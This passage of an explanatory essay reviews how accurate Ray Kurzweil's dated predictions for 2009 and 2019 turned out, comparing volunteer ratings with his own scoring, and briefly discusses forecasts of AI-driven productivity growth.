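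AI could raise growth a great deal without causing a singularity. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will raise productivity by 16 to 33 percent in total over one or two decades. Even 33 percent in one decade would add only about 3 percentage points to annual growth.

### How well did Kurzweil predict use?

Kurzweil has long used the growth of computing to predict how people will live, and his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, gave dates for his predictions. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked nine volunteers to judge 172 of the book's predictions for 2009. They rated predictions true or weakly true in 42 percent of their judgments, and false or weakly false in 46 percent. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30 percent and 57 percent.

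Kurzweil's own score was far higher. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 89 of 108 predictions as entirely correct and another 13 as essentially correct, for a total of 94 percent. His figure for a larger set of 147 was 86 percent, which Luu notes others often repeat. Vague wording and different ways of dividing a passage into separate predictions explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

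The predictions for 2019 did worse. In a 2020 follow-up, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements from the same book. They rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. The share rated true or weakly true fell from 42 to 24 percent when the forecast reached twice as far ahead.

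*Halfway to the Singularity* says the 2020 review also found that many of the predictions missed for 2009 had since come true, but the review only suggested this and did not test it. The review did propose a way to check whether Kurzweil is right about the direction of change but wrong about the speed. Most of the 2019 predictions should be true by 2029 if he is ten years too early, or by 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects.

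Slower hardware may explain some of Kurzweil's missed predictions, since price-performance also fell far behind the curve he published later. A commenter on Armstrong's review thought he had done better on software, such as speech recognition and translation, than on hardware. The volunteers all rejected his predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that convincing virtual touch would be widely available.

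But people can also leave a technology unused even when the hardware is good enough. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. Video calls had made this possible for years, yet most people preferred to meet in person. Remote meetings and classes became the norm in many places only in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home.
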